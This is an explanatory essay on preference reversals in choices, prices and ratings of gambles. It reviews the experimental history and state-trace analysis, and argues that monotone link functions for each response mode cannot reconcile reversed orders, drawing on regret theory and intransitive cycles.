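# Why monotone transforms for each response mode cannot absorb preference reversals

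## Choosing, pricing and rating the same options

A preference reversal occurs when a person ranks two options one way when asked one kind of question and the opposite way when asked another. Psychologists first demonstrated the pattern with simple gambles around 1970, and gambles are still the standard example. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used one bet with a 28/36 chance of winning $10 and another with a 3/36 chance of winning $100. Both pay nothing otherwise. Their expected values (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it) are close, at about $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the first bet to play, but when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most ask more for the second.

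Researchers call the first an H bet, for its high chance of a modest prize, and the second an L bet, for its low chance of a large one. Older papers use "P bet" and "$ bet" instead.

A response mode is the way a researcher asks for a preference. In choosing, a person sees both options and picks one. In pricing, she sees one option at a time and states either the lowest price she would sell it for or the highest price she would pay. In rating, she scores each option's attractiveness on an arbitrary scale. In matching, a fourth mode, the researcher leaves a number out of one option, and she fills it in so that the two options are equally good to her.

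Choosing the H bet while pricing the L bet higher is a standard reversal, and the opposite pattern is a nonstandard reversal. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a survey of the research, argues that the imbalance between the two is what needs explaining. Anyone who answers a little randomly will produce some reversals in both directions, which is compatible with a theory of rational choice, but a large surplus in one direction is harder for such a theory to explain.

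### Why the two answers conflict

Suppose a person chooses the H bet over the L bet, but asks $7 for the H bet and $9 for the L bet. If she prices the bets honestly, she is indifferent between the H bet and $7, and between the L bet and $9. She presumably prefers $9 to $7. So if her preferences are transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z), she prefers the L bet to the H bet, which contradicts her choice.

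An experimenter could exploit her with what economists call a money pump. He sells her the L bet for $9, the value she gave it. He then offers to swap it for the H bet, and she accepts because she prefers to play that one. Finally, he buys the H bet back for $7. She is $2 poorer and holds neither bet, and he can start again.

At least one assumption in the derivation must be false. One candidate is transitivity. Another is procedure invariance, the assumption that normatively equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Economists rarely stated this assumption before the reversal experiments because it seemed obvious. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) identified it in utility theory, which treats choices, prices and ratings as responses "all determined by the same underlying values". Under that theory,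 a person who prices the L bet higher should also choose it.

A third candidate explanation is that participants do not state their prices honestly. Experimenters guard against this with a device that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The participant owns a ticket to play the bet and names her minimum selling price. A random draw then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells and receives the offer; if it is lower, she plays the bet. Her price determines whether she sells but not how much she receives, so overstating it can only make her miss an offer she would have been glad to take. This argument relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which the parts that two lotteries have in common make no difference to a preference between them. Braga notes that this reliance went unremarked for over a decade. Someone who violates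 the axiom might misprice a bet under this device even if her preferences are transitive and satisfy procedure invariance.

### The history from 1968 to 1979

Earlier work gave reason to expect the reversals. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking*, a reprint of their 1968 monograph, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2006) described a simple gamble by four numbers: the probability of winning, the amount to win, the probability of losing and the amount to lose. They wanted to know how much weight people give to each, and found that the weights depended on the response mode. Attractiveness ratings and choices followed mainly the probabilities, whereas buying and selling prices followed mainly the amounts. Prices tracked the amount to win when people liked a bet and the amount to lose when they disliked it.

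In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recalls how the two psychologists explained the prices. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward for the chance of not winning, whereas choosing offers no such starting point. The adjustment is imprecise and usually too small. This does little harm for an H bet, which needs only a small adjustment, but an L bet needs a huge one, so a person who stops early ends up with a price that is much too high.

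If that was right, some pairs of bets should make people contradict themselves, and Lichtenstein and Slovic built such pairs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are $3.95 and $3.94.

In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between such pairs and, after about an hour of other work, named selling prices for the same bets one at a time. No money changed hands. Of all the answers, 42.5% were standard reversals and 3.1% were nonstandard. Of the 173 men, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the H bet. The men also marked how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and these ratings were as strong when they later reversed as when they stayed consistent, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

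A second experiment replaced selling prices with buying prices. Standard reversals fell to 27.1% and nonstandard ones rose to 12.7%, so the asymmetry shrank but remained. The third experiment, with only 14 participants, was designed to get carefully considered answers. The experimenter tested each man individually, asked him every question three times, reminded him of his earlier answers before the last round, and then had him play the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Standard reversals made up 32.1% of the answers and nonstandard ones 4.8%.

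Afterwards the experimenter interviewed eleven of these men and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after he explained the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Some of the men described two different procedures. One said that he assessed the L bet differently when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

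Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in 1973 in a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers who staked their own money. For one pair, in which each bet was worth nine 25-cent chips on average, the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them asked a higher price for the L bet. Among those who had chosen the H bet, 87% still asked more for the L bet. Knowing which bet a gambler had chosen was therefore almost no help in predicting which one he would price higher.

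Preference reversals drew economists' attention when two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to eliminate them. They listed thirteen reasons why reversals might be irrelevant to economics, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments that controlled for these one by one. By Braga's account, one group received a flat seven dollars and the other played or sold bets for real money, with one randomly selected task counting for payment so that accumulated winnings would not change participants' attitudes to risk. Prices contradicted 56% of the choices of H bets in the flat-fee group and 70% in the real-money group. Grether and Plott also suspected that the words "selling price" might prompt participants to haggle, so they asked some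 for the exact sum that would leave them indifferent, but this made little difference.

Slovic cites work from the 1990s that finally eliminated preference reversals in a market setting, using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the usual objections of 1979, that people did not care, did not understand or were bargaining, had failed to explain the reversals.

### Two readings of the same answers

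What do such answers say about the person who gives them? Slovic's review opens with a passage in which Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler borrow a joke about baseball umpires. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. Values might be like that, or like a body temperature: the quantity is there, and people report it as best they can, perhaps with a bias. Another umpire says of the pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". (A third umpire calls them as they are. People who knew their preferences as directly as that would not contradict themselves systematically, so the experiments leave him little to stand on.)

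On the first reading, each person has a stable value for each bet, and every response mode distorts it in its own way. Prices may run high and ratings may bunch near the top of the scale without any change in the underlying value. A reversal does not by itself show which mode is distorting the value. Slovic points out that calling the L bet "overpriced", as researchers often do, means only that its price is high relative to choice, and there is no special reason to treat choice as the measure of what the person truly prefers.

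The other reading, the constructed-preference hypothesis, is that people often form a preference while answering, by a process that depends on the question, instead of recalling a stored one. A person who prices a bet anchors on the prize and adjusts. When she chooses between two bets, she may go by the attribute that seems most important, ignore what the bets have in common, or look for a reason she could defend. These procedures may rank the bets differently, and there is no earlier ranking for them to match. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The hypothesis is compatible with someone having a settled preference for tea over coffee.

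### Orders, scales and separate link functions

The first reading suggests a way to model the data, based on the distinction between an order and a scale. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath illustrated this distinction in 1988 with two ways of weighing stones. A pan balance shows which of two stones is heavier without assigning a number to either. A sliding scale gives a number for each stone separately, and the order follows from the numbers. Choosing resembles using the pan balance, while pricing and rating resemble using the sliding scale. With stones, both methods give the same order.

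They agree even if the sliding scale is badly made. A bowl left on it might add 200 grams to every reading, and a worn spring might crowd the marks together at the heavy end. The readings and the gaps between them would then be wrong, but the heavier stone would still get the higher reading. Someone who knew about the bowl and the spring could work out the true weights from the readings.

A modeller who holds the first reading treats response modes as badly made scales of this kind. He gives each option $x$ one unobserved number, its latent value $v(x)$, and writes the response in mode $m$ as

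$$R_m(x) = f_m(v(x)) + b_m .$$

Here $f_m$ is the mode's link function, which turns latent value into a response and corresponds to the spring. Modellers usually require it to be monotone, meaning that a higher value never gets a lower response. The constant $b_m$, which corresponds to the bowl, is an offset added to every response in that mode. In the simplest version of the model, a person who is choosing takes the option with the higher latent value. If the response in every mode depends on an option only through the same number $v(x)$, the model is a single-value model.

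There are decent reasons to want a separate $f_m$ and $b_m$ for each mode. Responses come in different units, such as dollars or points on an arbitrary scale, so some conversion is unavoidable. People also shift their answers in ways that seem to have little to do with what they like. For example, they ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to play it. An offset is the natural correction, though it may be too simple. In the 1971 experiments, selling prices relative to expected value were only about 37 cents higher than buying prices for H bets, but more than $3.50 higher for L bets, although this comparison is rough because the two experiments used different bets and different people. The model also keeps what made utility theory useful, a single ranking of the options to which choices, prices and ratings can all contribute evidence.

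Some distortions do behave as the model requires. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) varied the context in which people judged gambles by skewing the set of gambles on offer. This changed the metric properties of the judgments, roughly the spacing between them, but had only a minimal effect on their order. In the same research, changing the response mode changed the order. A modeller who fits one link function to prices and another to ratings is treating response mode as if it, like context, changed the spacing and left the order largely intact.

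## Why an increasing transform cannot change an order

Separate link functions and offsets can absorb any difference in spacing between two response modes, but they cannot absorb a reversal, whichever functions the modeller picks. The argument has four premises.

1. Each option $x$ has one latent value $v(x)$, which all response modes share.
2. In each mode, the response is an increasing function of latent value, and a person who is choosing favours the option with the higher value.
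3. Within a mode, this function is the same for every option.
4. Random error does not change which response is typical. (The typical choice is the option a person would pick more often than not. The typical price or rating is the median of those she would give if someone asked her many times.)

Now suppose that a person typically chooses the H bet over the L bet. Then

$$v(H) > v(L),$$

$$f_m(v(H)) + b_m > f_m(v(L)) + b_m \quad \text{for every mode } m.$$

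The first line follows from premises 1, 2 and 4. The second follows from premises 2 and 3, because an increasing function gives the larger response to the larger value and both bets receive the same offset. By premise 4, the result also holds for her typical answers. She must therefore price and rate the H bet higher, so a standard reversal cannot be typical of her. The same proof with H and L exchanged rules out nonstandard reversals.

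Anyone who thinks that people typically reverse their preferences must therefore give up a premise, and the rival theories differ over which. Premise 1 is false under contingent weighting theory, in which payoffs count for more in pricing than in rating or choosing. It is also false under theories in which people combine probability and payoff by a different rule in each mode, and under the constructed-preference hypothesis, in which there may be no value before someone asks. Premise 3 is false under expression theory, in which people place each bet on a scale that runs between that bet's own best and worst outcomes. Premise 4 is false under error models. Giving up premise 2 does not help, although it looks like the easiest to attack because nobody has observed a link function.

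### Offsets, logarithms, ceilings and noise

*A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals* (Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum, 1992) provides data for checking the proof. One group of students rated the attractiveness of bets from 0 to 80, and another group stated the most they would pay to play the same bets. A .94 chance of $3 (the H bet) got a mean rating of 55 and a mean price of $2.03. A .05 chance of $56.70 (the L bet) got a mean rating of 42 and a mean price of $3.12. The ratings therefore favour the H bet, but the prices favour the L bet.

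| Device applied to both prices | .94 chance of $3 | .05 chance of $56.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.03 | $3.12 |
| Offset (subtract $1) | $1.03 | $2.12 |
| Rescaling (double) | $4.06 | $6.24 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| Sigmoid centred on $2.50 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Ceiling at $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cut-points at $1, $3 and $5 | second category | third category |

The transform never moves the H bet above the L bet. At most it produces a tie, which happens when the function has a flat stretch and both bets fall on it. A ceiling is one kind of flat stretch. Rating cut-points create several, because a person who rates bets as "attractive" or "very attractive" gives the same answer for every value between two cut-points and a higher answer once the value passes the next one. Flat stretches weaken the > in the second line of the proof to ≥. The same holds for the ratings, so a modeller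 can apply a different function of this kind to each scale and the two modes will still never agree on a winner.

An offset is most plausible as an explanation for the gap between selling and buying prices. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, asked 48 students for both buying and selling prices of the same 36 bets. Selling prices were $2.35 higher on average, and the two sets of prices put the bets in similar but not identical orders. In a quarter of the 55 pairs with matching expected values, the median buying price was higher for the H bet and the median selling price was higher for the L bet. No pair showed the opposite pattern. An offset can account for the average gap but not for these reversals.

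In choice, an offset has no effect, because adding any constant $b$ to the values of both options leaves their difference unchanged: $(v(H)+b)-(v(L)+b) = v(H)-v(L)$.

A noise parameter has more effect, though not the one needed. Modellers often write the probability of choosing the H bet as

$$P(H) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v(H)-v(L))/\tau}},$$

where the noise parameter $\tau$ is a positive number that grows as choices become more random. If the H bet is worth one unit more than the L bet, a person chooses it 99% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.2, 73% of the time when $\tau$ is 1, and 52% of the time when $\tau$ is 10. Raising $\tau$ further brings the figure closer to 50% but never below it.

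A constant added to only one of the options can flip a choice. Suppose a person slightly favors whichever option is on the left, so that option gets a bonus. Let the H bet be worth half a unit more than the L bet, let the bonus be one unit, and let $\tau$ be 1. She picks the H bet 82% of the time when it is on the left and only 38% of the time when it is on the right. An experimenter who always printed the H bet on the right would conclude that she prefers the L bet.

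The remedy is to show each bet on the left in half of the trials. Her average is then 60%, close to the 62% she would show with no bias. The better option keeps its majority however large the bonus is. If $F$ is the curve above with $\tau = 1$, $d$ is the difference in value and $\beta$ is the bonus, the average is half of $F(d+\beta)+F(d-\beta)$. Because the curve is symmetric, $F(d-\beta)=1-F(\beta-d)$, and $F(\beta-d)$ is smaller than $F(\beta+d)$ whenever $d$ is positive, so the sum exceeds 1 and the average exceeds one half. Mellers, Chang and colleagues randomised the sides when they asked people which of two bets they preferred and how strongly. These preferences still conflicted with selling prices.

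### What happens if the function can have any shape

Suppose the price of a bet is $g(v)$, where $v$ is the value that governs choice and $g$ can be any function. To put the prices of two bets in the opposite order to their values, $g$ would have to decrease somewhere between those values. The definition allows this, but people both value a bet more and price it higher when its probability of winning or its prize goes up, so $g$ must be increasing.

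The worst bet in a set has the lowest probability and the smallest prize. If we gradually improve both until the bet has the highest probability and the largest prize, its value $v$ and its price $g(v)$ rise throughout. If $v$ changes without jumps, it passes through every level between the values of the worst and best bets. For any two of these levels, $u$ and a higher one $w$, the bet reaches $u$ first and its price rises before it reaches $w$, so $g(w) > g(u)$. This means $g$ is increasing over that range, which includes the value of every bet in the set.

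Premise 2 therefore needs no separate defence here. It follows from premises 1 and 3 together with two facts that hardly anyone disputes.

The students' mean responses show the same conflict without any reference to a function's shape. Their mean price was $3.15 for a .94 chance of $5.40, $3.12 for the L bet, and $2.03 for a .94 chance of $3. So a .94 chance of some prize a little below $5.40 should have a mean price of exactly $3.12. On a single-value model, this new bet has the same latent value as the L bet, because the two have the same price and an increasing function gives different values different prices. It should therefore get the L bet's rating of 42, but it is plainly better than a .94 chance of $3, which the students rated 55.

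The argument assumes that both measures rise with both attributes. They did in these experiments, though Mellers and colleagues point out that a larger chance of winning $0 presumably makes a bet no more attractive. The assumption seems safe for bets with prizes above $0.

It also assumes that $v$ behaves like a value. A single number could store a bet's probability in its odd decimal places and its prize in its even ones. Any two responses would then be functions of that number, and the single-value model could fit everything. But such a number doesn't rise steadily as the bet improves, and it would be strange to call it how much someone likes the bet. In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove a more general result about how many hidden quantities lie behind a set of responses. They rule out such codes by requiring the function from hidden quantities to responses to be continuous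 and one-to-one, with a continuous inverse.

One shared value therefore cannot determine both the choice and the price. Two bets that a person likes equally when choosing can have different prices, so the price is not a function, increasing or otherwise, of the value that governs choice. It must depend on something else about the bet.

### Scaling, combining and responding

In 1971, Birnbaum, Parducci and Gifford proposed a three-stage description of judgment. It shows where a cause of preference reversals other than an increasing transform might act, and Mellers and colleagues use it to sort theories of these reversals.

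The first stage, $H$, turns each attribute into its subjective counterpart. (This $H$ has nothing to do with the H bet.) A probability $p$ becomes a subjective probability $s = H_P(p)$, and an amount of money $a$ becomes a utility $u = H_A(a)$. When Daniel Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of money, he was proposing a form for $H_A$. The second stage, $C$, combines the two into an overall impression $\Psi = C(s,u)$, for instance by multiplying them. The third stage, $J$, turns the impression into a response:

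$$R = J\big(C(H_P(p), H_A(a))\big).$$

$\Psi$ is the latent value, and $J$ is the link function with its offset built in. A single-value model holds $H$ and $C$ fixed and lets only $J$ differ between modes. If $J$ is increasing in every mode, the responses stay in the order of $\Psi$. Changing $H$ or $C$ can change $\Psi$ and therefore the order of the responses.

The theories differ in which function they change. Contingent weighting changes the weights of the attributes, which Mellers and colleagues count as a change in $H$. Their own change-of-process theory changes $C$. Expression theory keeps $H$ and $C$ the same and changes $J$, but it can still produce reversals because its $J$ differs from one bet to the next.

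The scheme also provides a test, which is to give people the same few options in two different sets and see whether the shared options keep their order. If they do, a change in $J$ is enough to explain any difference in the answers. If they don't, and $J$ is the same for every option, something changed at an earlier stage.

A change of context should shift ratings without changing their order. People call a 50-gram weight heavy or light depending on the other weights they have handled, but they don't get confused about which weights are heavier. Mellers and colleagues embedded the same 36 bets among 195 others in two versions of an experiment. Most of the others had low expected values in one version and high expected values in the other. Each of the 36 bets got a higher mean rating in the version with mostly low values, by 10 points on average, while buying prices hardly changed. The researchers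 explain the ratings with Parducci's range-frequency theory, on which a rating is a compromise between the option's position within the set's range and the number of other options it beats. A middling bet beats more of the others when most of them have low expected values.

When the researchers plotted the 36 ratings from one context against the 36 from the other, the points fell close to a single rising curve, which was bent and lay above the diagonal. An increasing $J$ for each context can describe such a curve.

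### Plotting one mode against another

Donald Bamber introduced state-trace analysis in 1979 as a way to find out how many latent variables lie behind two measures. The researcher plots one point for each condition, with one measure on each axis. Psychologists call this plot a state trace. If a single latent variable determines both measures, all the points must lie on the curve that varying it produces. If both measures also rise with the latent variable, the curve must rise from left to right.

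Consider four invented bets, made from two probabilities and two prizes. W, the worst, is a 30% chance of $4 and B, the best, is a 90% chance of $12. The H bet is a 90% chance of $4, and the L bet is a 30% chance of $12. Suppose a person's ratings and prices come out like this:

```
 price
   $9 |                                  B
   $8 |
   $7 |
   $6 |
   $5 |              L
   $4 |
   $3 |                        H
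   $2 |
   $1 |    W
      +----|---------|---------|---------|---
           10        30        50        70   rating
```

No rising curve passes through all four points, because H is below and to the right of L. Stretching or squeezing either axis moves the points but doesn't change that order. If the two bets exchanged prices, a rising curve would fit, and however uneven its slope, it would be consistent with a single latent value.

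Ashby and Bamber say the method detects a bottleneck. The experimenter varies two things, here probability and prize, and records two responses. If both responses depend on the bet only through a single number, they cannot vary as freely as the bets do. In their terms, an input function turns the bet into the number, and two output functions turn the number into responses. Here $H$ and $C$ together make up the input function, and each mode's $J$ is an output function.

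Neither outcome of such a plot is conclusive by itself. According to Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, points that lie on one rising curve may reflect one latent variable, or several that affect both measures in the same way. Points that do not may reflect several latent variables, or one latent variable and a measure that fails to rise with it. Dunn and colleagues leave the experimenter to judge which explanation is more reasonable. That can be hard in research on memory or categorisation, because performance may peak at a middling level of the latent variable, and Ashby and Bamber argue that the method should not require rising curves at all. It is easier with bets, because prices and ratings both go up when a bet improves, so the gradual-improvement argument already rules out a measure that fails to rise with the latent variable.

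In the state traces for bets, two contexts with the same response mode gave points near a single curve. In a second experiment, Mellers and colleagues plotted mean prices against mean ratings for 60 common bets in which people could win or lose money. These points did not fall along a single curve, most clearly in the context where the other bets were poor. The invented plot above shows the same pattern, with W and L on one line and H and B on another.

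This counts against the four premises as a set but doesn't identify the false one. A response scale that varies from bet to bet will scatter the points just as a second latent value will. Ashby and Bamber stress that the method can show how many quantities vary, but not whether they belong to one mental system or several. Real data also contain measurement error, so a small step down may be due to chance. Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2019) are among those who have developed statistical tests for this, in *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity*.

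The criterion also applies outside gambling. Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, uses it on questionnaires, where two items can measure a single trait only if answers to one rise with answers to the other. He concludes that tests of the "Big Five" personality traits are not based on five latent dimensions.

### Interactions that a transform can and cannot remove

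Experimental psychologists face the same issue with interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Some interactions exist only because of the scale. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, although the two changes in speed are equal. The benefit of an extra 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed only when it is measured in time.

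Prices for bets show this kind of interaction. For a $3 prize, raising the chance of winning from .52 to .94 raised the students' mean price from $1.42 to $2.03, a gain of 61 cents. For a $56.70 prize, the same change raised it from $22.15 to $36.68, a gain of $14.53. Most of the difference between these gains disappears on a logarithmic scale, because the first price rose by a factor of 1.43 and the second by a factor of 1.66.

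Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out when this can happen. His example is a memory experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Recall is only an indicator of the quality of the stored information, and usually all anyone knows is that better information gives better recall, so the faster fall doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four curves that satisfy this requirement and used each to convert recall back into quality. With two of them, forgetting was still faster in the same condition, with the third it was equally fast in both, and with the fourth it was slower. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, since such a curve steepens in one part and flattens in another.

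The effect of probability on ratings of the common bets shrank as the prize grew when most of the other bets were poor, but increased with the prize when most were rich. Someone who ran only one version might have mistaken the pattern for a fact about how people combine probability and payoff. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) had already warned against this after finding that changing the set of stimuli can create an interaction and even reverse it.

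No increasing transform can remove a crossover interaction, in which the effect of one factor changes direction with the level of the other, so that A scores higher than B in one condition and lower in the other. A preference reversal is a crossover interaction between the bet and the response mode, because the H bet comes out ahead in one mode and behind in the other.

The graph shows the crossing reliably only when the response modes are along the bottom and each bet has its own line. The H bet is then on top for ratings (55 against 42) and underneath for prices ($2.03 against $3.12). If the bets are along the bottom and each mode has its own line, the ratings line runs far above the price line. That gap is meaningless because it compares a rating of 55 with a price of $2.03, and a modeller who gives each mode its own increasing transform and offset can move the lines up and down. Separate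 transforms are more permissive than the single transform Loftus had in mind, but they can't change the order of the bets within a mode, so they don't remove the kind of crossing in the first graph.

The order of responses can rule out additivity even without a crossing. Loftus relays a test from measurement theory called double cancellation, which needs at least three levels of each factor. Suppose that after some transform a response is the sum of a contribution from probability and a contribution from prize. Call three probabilities $p, q, r$ and three prizes $a, b, c$, and use the same letters for their contributions. If $r+b \ge q+c$ and $q+a \ge p+b$, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling $b$ and $q$ gives $r+a \ge p+c$. If the responses satisfy the first two inequalities but violate the third, no increasing transform will make the attributes additive.

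A failure of this test within one mode would be evidence about $C$, not evidence that two modes use different values. Prices and ratings of simple bets each come close to passing. Mellers and colleagues found increasing transforms that made the ratings nearly additive, and others that did the same for the prices. Each mode gives an orderly ranking, and the conflict appears only when one compares the two rankings.

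A transform might remove most of the interactions that psychologists publish. Wagenmakers and colleagues plotted all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that clearly crossed, though they had to classify 31 of the 66 by eye because the articles left out the necessary tests. Many of the rest were borderline cases in which two conditions looked tied. They advise caution with these when a task is so hard or so easy that everyone scores alike, since a floor or ceiling can hide a small difference. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned that a transform can remove some interactions and not others. A modeller who tries a new link function on a preference reversal is following a habit that works well for most published interactions.

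## Experiments in which the order itself changes with the question

If choices and prices put the same bets in different orders, no increasing transform can reconcile them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether this happens, and why, in the first study of their 1990 paper. They used 18 triples, each with an H bet, an L bet and a sure sum of money. Participants chose between pairs of options from each triple and stated a cash price for each bet.

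The 179 people with complete data chose the H bet over the L bet in 74% of cases but priced it higher in only 34%. Standard reversals made up 45% of the responses and nonstandard reversals 4%. Prices therefore contradicted about 61% of the choices of an H bet and about 15% of the choices of an L bet.

The first two figures imply many reversals. If people choose the H bet in 74% of cases but price it higher in only 34%, then in at least 40% of cases they choose it without pricing it higher. This holds whatever scale they use for their prices.

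### Paying people for the order of their prices

Reversals were just as common with real payoffs, at 46%. Earlier experiments had paid people too, but Holt (1986) and Karni and Safra (1987) had argued that the payment schemes themselves could produce reversals in people whose preferences are transitive but violate the independence axiom. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) explain this argument in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*.

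*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes how Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used what they called an ordinal payoff scheme. The experimenters drew a pair of bets at random. Half the time, the participant played the bet she had chosen from that pair, and half the time the one she had priced higher.

Only the order of her prices therefore affects which bets she plays. If her true prices are $7 for the H bet and $9 for the L bet, she could double both or add $5 to both and still play the same bets.

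An increasing transform of people's true prices cannot change which bet has the higher price, so the 45% of responses that were standard reversals need some other explanation. This holds whether people ask for too much out of a habit of bargaining or squeeze all their prices into a range that seems respectable, as long as the prices they report are an increasing transform of their true ones.

The scheme itself could encourage reversals among participants who like coin tosses, but it should then produce standard and nonstandard reversals equally often, and the observed rates were 45% and 4%. A participant who prefers the H bet can make sure of playing it by choosing it and pricing it higher. If she reverses, a coin toss decides which bet she plays, which she might like if she violates the independence axiom. She can get that coin toss either by choosing the L bet and pricing the H bet higher,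 or by choosing the H bet and pricing the L bet higher. If she cares only about her overall chances of each prize, she has no reason to prefer one way to the other.

### Placing a sure sum between the two prices

The sure sums helped show which answers were inconsistent with the others. Suppose a person chooses the H bet but prices it at $7 and the L bet at $9, and the sure sum in the triple is $8. Her prices imply that she should choose the L bet over $8, and $8 over the H bet. Her actual choices may agree with both prices, one of them or neither.

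The researchers had 620 response patterns in which someone made a standard reversal and the sure sum lay between her two prices. They sorted them like this:

| L bet or $8? | H bet or $8? | Diagnosis | Share of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| L bet | $8 | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| $8 | $8 | L bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| L bet | H bet | H bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| $8 | H bet | L bet overpriced and H bet underpriced | 18.4% |

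A person who takes the L bet over $8 and $8 over the H bet has made choices that agree with her prices, but because she also chose the H bet over the L bet, her choices are intransitive. Someone who takes $8 over both bets has made transitive choices, but she overpriced the L bet, since she priced it at $9 and then turned it down for $8. Across all the rows, people overpriced the L bet in 84% of the patterns and underpriced the H bet in about 25%.

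On this evidence, the main cause of the reversals is a failure of procedure invariance, mostly due to the high prices people set for the L bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed these high prices to people giving payoffs more weight when they price bets than when they choose between them.

They also cautioned that "overpricing" could reflect a bias in choosing rather than in pricing. Suppose the L bet is worth $9 to someone, but long odds put her off whenever she has to choose. She takes the $8 instead of the bet, and her choice is recorded in the table as overpricing of the L bet. A bias in pricing would produce the same entry.

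### Regret theory and choices that go round in a circle

The 10% figure is a problem for regret theory, which economists proposed in 1982 and soon applied to preference reversals. In this theory, how a person values an option depends on what she would have received from the alternative, so her choices don't reflect a separate value for each option. The theory can therefore explain reversals without assuming any difference between choosing and pricing.

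Suppose that in state of the world $j$, which has probability $p_j$, one option pays $x_j$ and the other pays $y_j$. She prefers the first option if

$$\sum_j p_j\,\rho(x_j, y_j) > 0,$$

where $\rho(x,y)$ measures the advantage of getting $x$ when the alternative would have paid $y$. This advantage grows with $x$, and swapping the two payoffs changes only its sign. The theory's distinctive assumption is regret aversion, which means that large differences count for more than the small differences that make them up. If $x > y > z$, then

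$$\rho(x,z) > \rho(x,y) + \rho(y,z).$$

If the two sides were equal, $\rho(x,y)$ would be the utility of $x$ minus the utility of $y$. The sum would then split into one total for each option, and regret theory would reduce to expected utility theory, with a single value for each bet.

One of the triples that Loomes and colleagues used shows what the assumption can do:

| Option | 40% of the time | 30% of the time | 30% of the time |
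|---|---|---|---|
| L bet | £10.00 | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| H bet | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1.00 |
| Sure sum | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 |

For a simple $\rho$ that satisfies the conditions, take the squared difference in pounds, with a minus sign if the first option pays less. Comparing the H bet with the L bet gives

$$-0.4(2.5)^2 + 0.3(4.5)^2 - 0.3(2)^2 \approx 2.4,$$

so she chooses the H bet. The same calculation gives the sure sum an advantage of about 0.4 over the H bet, and the L bet an advantage of 7.6 over the sure sum. She prefers the H bet to the L bet, the L bet to £5, and £5 to the H bet.

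The cash sum she finds exactly as good as the L bet is about £6.15, and for the H bet it is about £4.93. If she states these sums honestly as her prices, she makes a standard reversal with no bias in either mode. Her choices and prices come from the same preferences, which cannot be represented by one number per bet.

If most reversals came about this way, people in the 1990 study should have chosen the L bet over the sure sum and the sure sum over the H bet. They did so in only a tenth of the reversal patterns.

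Loomes and Pogrebna give two reasons to be wary of that figure. First, the ordinal payoff scheme gave participants no incentive to state exact prices, yet the diagnostic relies on how large the prices are. Second, a sure sum fixed in advance can fall outside the range in which a particular person's choices would form a cycle. For the regret-averse person above, this range is only £4.93 to £6.15.

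Together, the two problems can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose she states £5 for the H bet and £9 for the L bet, knowing that only the order of her prices matters, and the sure sum is £7. She takes £7 over either bet. The diagnostic attributes her reversal to overpricing of the L bet, although it came from intransitive preferences. An increasing transform of her prices cannot create a reversal, but it can cause the diagnostic to misidentify the reason for one.

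#### Looking for cycles without any prices

Loomes and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for choices only. They gave 200 people 20 choices each, 15 of them from five triples like the one above. The three choices from a triple were usually on the same sheet, and participants could go back and change their answers, so anyone who wanted to be consistent had the opportunity. One randomly selected choice counted for payment.

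On the triple in the table, 28 of 100 people made the cycle that regret theory allows, and one person made the opposite cycle. Over all ten triples in the experiment, about 17% of the responses were predicted cycles and 3.5% were opposite ones. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction and 11 in both. Nobody priced anything, so the cycles can't come from a difference between choosing and pricing.

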